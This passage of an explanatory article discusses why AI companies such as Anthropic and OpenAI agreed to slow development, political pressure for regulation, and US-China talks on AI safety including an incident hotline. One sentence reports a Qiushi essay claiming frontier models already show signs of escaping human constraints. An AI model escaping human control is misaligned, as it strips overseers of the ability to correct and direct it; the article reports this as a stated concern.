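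Berkowitz suggests that companies might also restrain themselves first to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The timing supports this. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. A company facing a possible ban would prefer evaluators and a voluntary accord.

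But fear of regulation can't be the whole explanation. Hassabis and Amodei had favored a slower pace in January, and Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, before the political pressure peaked in September. Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas, which would be odd if his main aim were to avoid regulation. Fear of regulation explains the accord better than it explains Anthropic's delay, which no official had demanded.

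The companies probably had several motives, and people within each company had different ones. Outsiders can learn more from what a company does when its rivals haven't agreed to do the same. By that standard, Anthropic has shown some willingness to slow down alone, while the clearest step OpenAI took alone was to delay selling shares. On 29 September, the day it signed the accord, OpenAI also unveiled products designed to make AI more capable and more independent.

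### What Washington and Beijing have said

Even a binding rule for American companies would not cover Chinese ones. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Trump warned tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss the danger. After Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. Axios reported that the countries would also hold a regular dialogue on AI.

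Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

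Chinese warnings have become stronger too. According to an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an explosion in their intelligence could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they have their own reason to want restraint, and Berkowitz's remark is out of date. But publishing an essay in a party journal requires no more sacrifice than an American executive's post on social media.

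A hotline could help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and it could give each side evidence about dangers the other has discovered, but it won't reveal whether the other side is speeding up. Both governments can promise to keep AI under human control while they race, since each may believe it will control its own systems. Neither the hotline nor the promise commits either country to slow down, or shows what it would do if the other slowed down first.
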